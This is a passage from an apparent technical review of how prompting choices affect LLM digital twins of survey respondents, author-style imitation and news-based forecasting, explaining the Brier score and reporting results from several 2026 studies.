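If only some answers bear on a question, selecting them should beat supplying them all. The best evidence comes from Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, who worked with the purchase questions in Twin-2K-500. Each question shows a product and a price and asks whether the person would buy it. Their method has three steps:

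1. A model reads the purchase questions, without people's answers, and proposes traits that might matter, such as restraint in spending.
2. The model finds each person's earlier answers on those traits. The researchers keep a trait only if adding its answers makes predictions more accurate for 20 people and 20 products. Two of the six proposed traits passed.
3. The model writes a rule for when each trait should change a prediction and in which direction.

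The final prompt contained seven answers per person, four about spending and three about liking unusual brands, plus the rule. Deng and colleagues tested it with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 30 other people and 20 other products. People had answered these questions twice, in the third and fourth waves of the survey, so each prediction has two scores.

| What the model read | Accuracy, third wave | Accuracy, fourth wave |
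|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.573 | 0.558 |
| Seven selected answers and the rule | 0.623 | 0.626 |
| The same method with two traits that had failed the test | 0.571 | 0.558 |

The prompt in the third row was also short but did no better than the full transcript, so shortening alone doesn't explain the gain. Selecting answers that had proved useful mattered. But the seven answers also came with instructions for using them, which the full transcript did not, and the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the selection and how much from the instructions.

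People repeated their own purchase decisions 85 percent of the time. On a scale from chance (50 percent) to that figure, using only the selected answers moved the model from about a fifth of the way up to just over a third. The larger gpt-5.4 scored about 0.61 in both waves when it read everything, and the study could not distinguish this from the small model's result with seven answers. Selection may therefore matter less with a stronger model.

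The method failed on the dataset's experiments about biased reasoning. Deng and colleagues tried nine traits on groups of up to 20 people, and none detectably improved accuracy. With no personal information, the small model already scored 68 to 70 percent, close to the 71.72 percent that Toubia and colleagues got from whole transcripts, although they used another model and also counted the purchase questions. A filter can't find useful answers when no earlier answer bears on the target question.

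#### Rewriting the history instead

Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a model rewrite each person's transcript as a three-part profile covering who the person is, how they make decisions and what they value. With 100 people, using the profile instead of the raw transcript raised accuracy by 1.27 points on gpt-5.4-nano and 1.19 points on gpt-5.4-mini. Compared with an ordinary profile of the same length, written by the same model without the three-part plan, the gain was 1.05 points on nano and 0.57 on mini, and the gain on mini could be due to chance.

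Removing only the part on values lowered accuracy by 1.44 and 1.22 points, while removing only the part on how the person makes decisions changed it by −0.59 and +0.17, which is indistinguishable from no change. The gains come mostly from the purchase questions, which make up a third of the score. When Ye and colleagues gave all 17 tasks equal weight, only mini's gain over the raw transcript stayed significant.

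Rewriting can also lose information. In tests by Toubia and colleagues, a plain summary scored 68.02 percent and the full text scored 71.72 percent. With all 728 answers available, Kinzinger and Hartmann's models also scored up to about 10 points higher with the raw answers than with a summary.

#### Relevance to the question

Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked answers by how evenly people's responses to a question divide, on the theory that a question everyone answers alike provides little information about anyone. Random selections of the same size did just as well. This is a poor test of filtering, because the ranking was the same for every target question. They suggest that ranking answers by relevance to the question being predicted, which they did not try, might beat random selection.

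*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) has a design that suits the problem. One prompt contains only background facts, and a second adds a summary of the person's earlier answers. Two more also add the earlier answers closest to the target question, one selecting them by shared words and the other by embeddings. A team copying this design should include a prompt with the same number of randomly chosen answers, for the reasons given in the discussion of fair tests.

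### Writing like a particular author

When the target is an author's text, the prompt usually includes a few samples of the author's earlier writing. Unlike a random document from another source, a sample on an unrelated subject may still show how the author opens a paragraph, hedges or signs off. Even a randomly chosen sample plausibly helps, but the choice of samples can still matter.

Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, tested that choice on 8,834 scientific abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts by real users. The model received a short description of each text, such as a review's product, star rating and one-line summary, and had to write the text as its author would. Some prompts included the four of the author's earlier texts that were most similar to the task, and others included four of the author's texts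 drawn at random.

Similar samples beat random ones in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three kinds of text and three scores based on shared words, but the improvement may not be in style. An earlier review of a similar product contains words that the new review is also likely to use, and those words raise the score whether or not the output sounds like the author. Patel and colleagues make the same criticism of these scores and therefore also had a model judge the style. The subject words help a team that wants an accurate draft, but a team that wants a convincing imitation should have a model or human readers judge the output.

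In another experiment, a model listed 28 features of an author's style, such as sentence length, hedging and typical openings, with quotations as evidence. Replacing the samples with this profile gave worse results in all 27 comparisons. But when the model wrote a draft from the samples and then revised it using the profile, it beat the ordinary prompt with the same samples in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10.2 percent on average. A single prompt that told the model to identify the author's habits silently before writing did almost as well with much less computation.

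Profiles based on four samples can be useful or misleading. One recorded a reviewer's unusual sign-off word for word, and the reviewer used it again. Another, based on four impersonal abstracts, included an instruction to avoid the first person, but the author's next abstract contained "we propose". With only four texts, a chance feature can look like a habit. Patel and colleagues used four samples throughout, so their study doesn't show how many are enough.

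### The Brier score

A forecast is a probability, and a single outcome can't show whether it was right. If a forecaster gives a strike a 70 percent chance of ending by Friday and it continues, the forecast may still have been a good one. The usual solution is to score many forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the strike ends, the forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it continues, the forecast scores (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49.

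Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If they think an event has a 30 percent chance, forecasting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 0 gives 0.30, which is worse.

Two simple baselines help in judging a forecasting score. Forecasting 0.5 every time always scores 0.25. If a share b of the events happen, forecasting b every time scores b × (1 − b). When 15 percent happen, this is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.127, so a score that sounds good may be no better than the score from forecasting 15 percent every time.

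### News for forecasts

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues published a forecasting system that later work has often copied. A model writes search queries for a question, retrieves news articles from before the forecast date, rates each article's relevance and keeps the highest-rated. It then summarizes them, makes several forecasts and takes the median. The relevance filter is the same kind used for factual questions.

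Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built a version of this system with small models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested it on 500 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and 15 percent of the events happened. From a collection of 17.4 million news articles, the system could retrieve only those that a crawler had saved before the forecast date. Without this restriction, it could retrieve an article written after the event, which would contain the answer and which any relevance filter would rank first. The articles' own dates were unreliable, and some were as late as 2029.

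The ordinary filter kept up to 10 articles that scored at least 4 out of 6 for relevance, and the stricter one kept up to 5 that scored at least 5. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and shows what a model's Brier score would have been if all its forecasts had been lower by its average overestimate.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Brier score after lowering |
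|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, news | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, news, stricter filter and changed prompt | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.126 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, news | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.117 |
| Base rate, always 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

News made both models worse. With the ordinary filter, Qwen scored 0.250, the same as forecasting 0.5 every time. No version beat always forecasting the base rate, though nobody knew in advance that exactly 15 percent of the events would happen. The market's prices scored 0.074, so better forecasts were possible.

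The stricter filter appears to recover most of the loss, but Lu and Zhang changed the prompt at the same time. Their new prompt emphasized base rates and included an instruction to discount speculative coverage, which could lower the forecasts even if no articles were removed. Separating the two effects would require testing the new prompt with the old filter and the old prompt with the new filter. Testing the new prompt without news would also help, since the model did worse with the stricter filter and new prompt than with the old prompt and no news.

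After the correction in the last column, Qwen's three scores lie between 0.126 and 0.134, which suggests that nearly all of the harm came from forecasts that were too high overall. Articles tend to cover things that might happen, and a small model seems to take the coverage as evidence that they will. But the news slightly improved how the models ranked events. The chance that a model gave a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that didn't rose from 0.707 to 0.722 for Qwen and from 0.719 to 0.750 for Hermes. Similarly, a person's earlier answers improved the digital twins' correlation more than their accuracy.

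Lu and Zhang also tried keeping only the articles from the 2,000 most frequent publishers, which left Qwen's score almost unchanged, at 0.248. When they instead kept every article, made a separate forecast from each, plus one forecast without any articles, and took the median, the score improved to 0.222.

These results come from small models, and a larger one might discount speculative articles without being told to, so a team with a stronger model should test that model with and without news before building a filter. If adding news raises all the forecasts but ranks the events more accurately by likelihood, the team can measure the average overestimate on past questions and subtract it. This takes less work than filtering and keeps any useful information from the articles.
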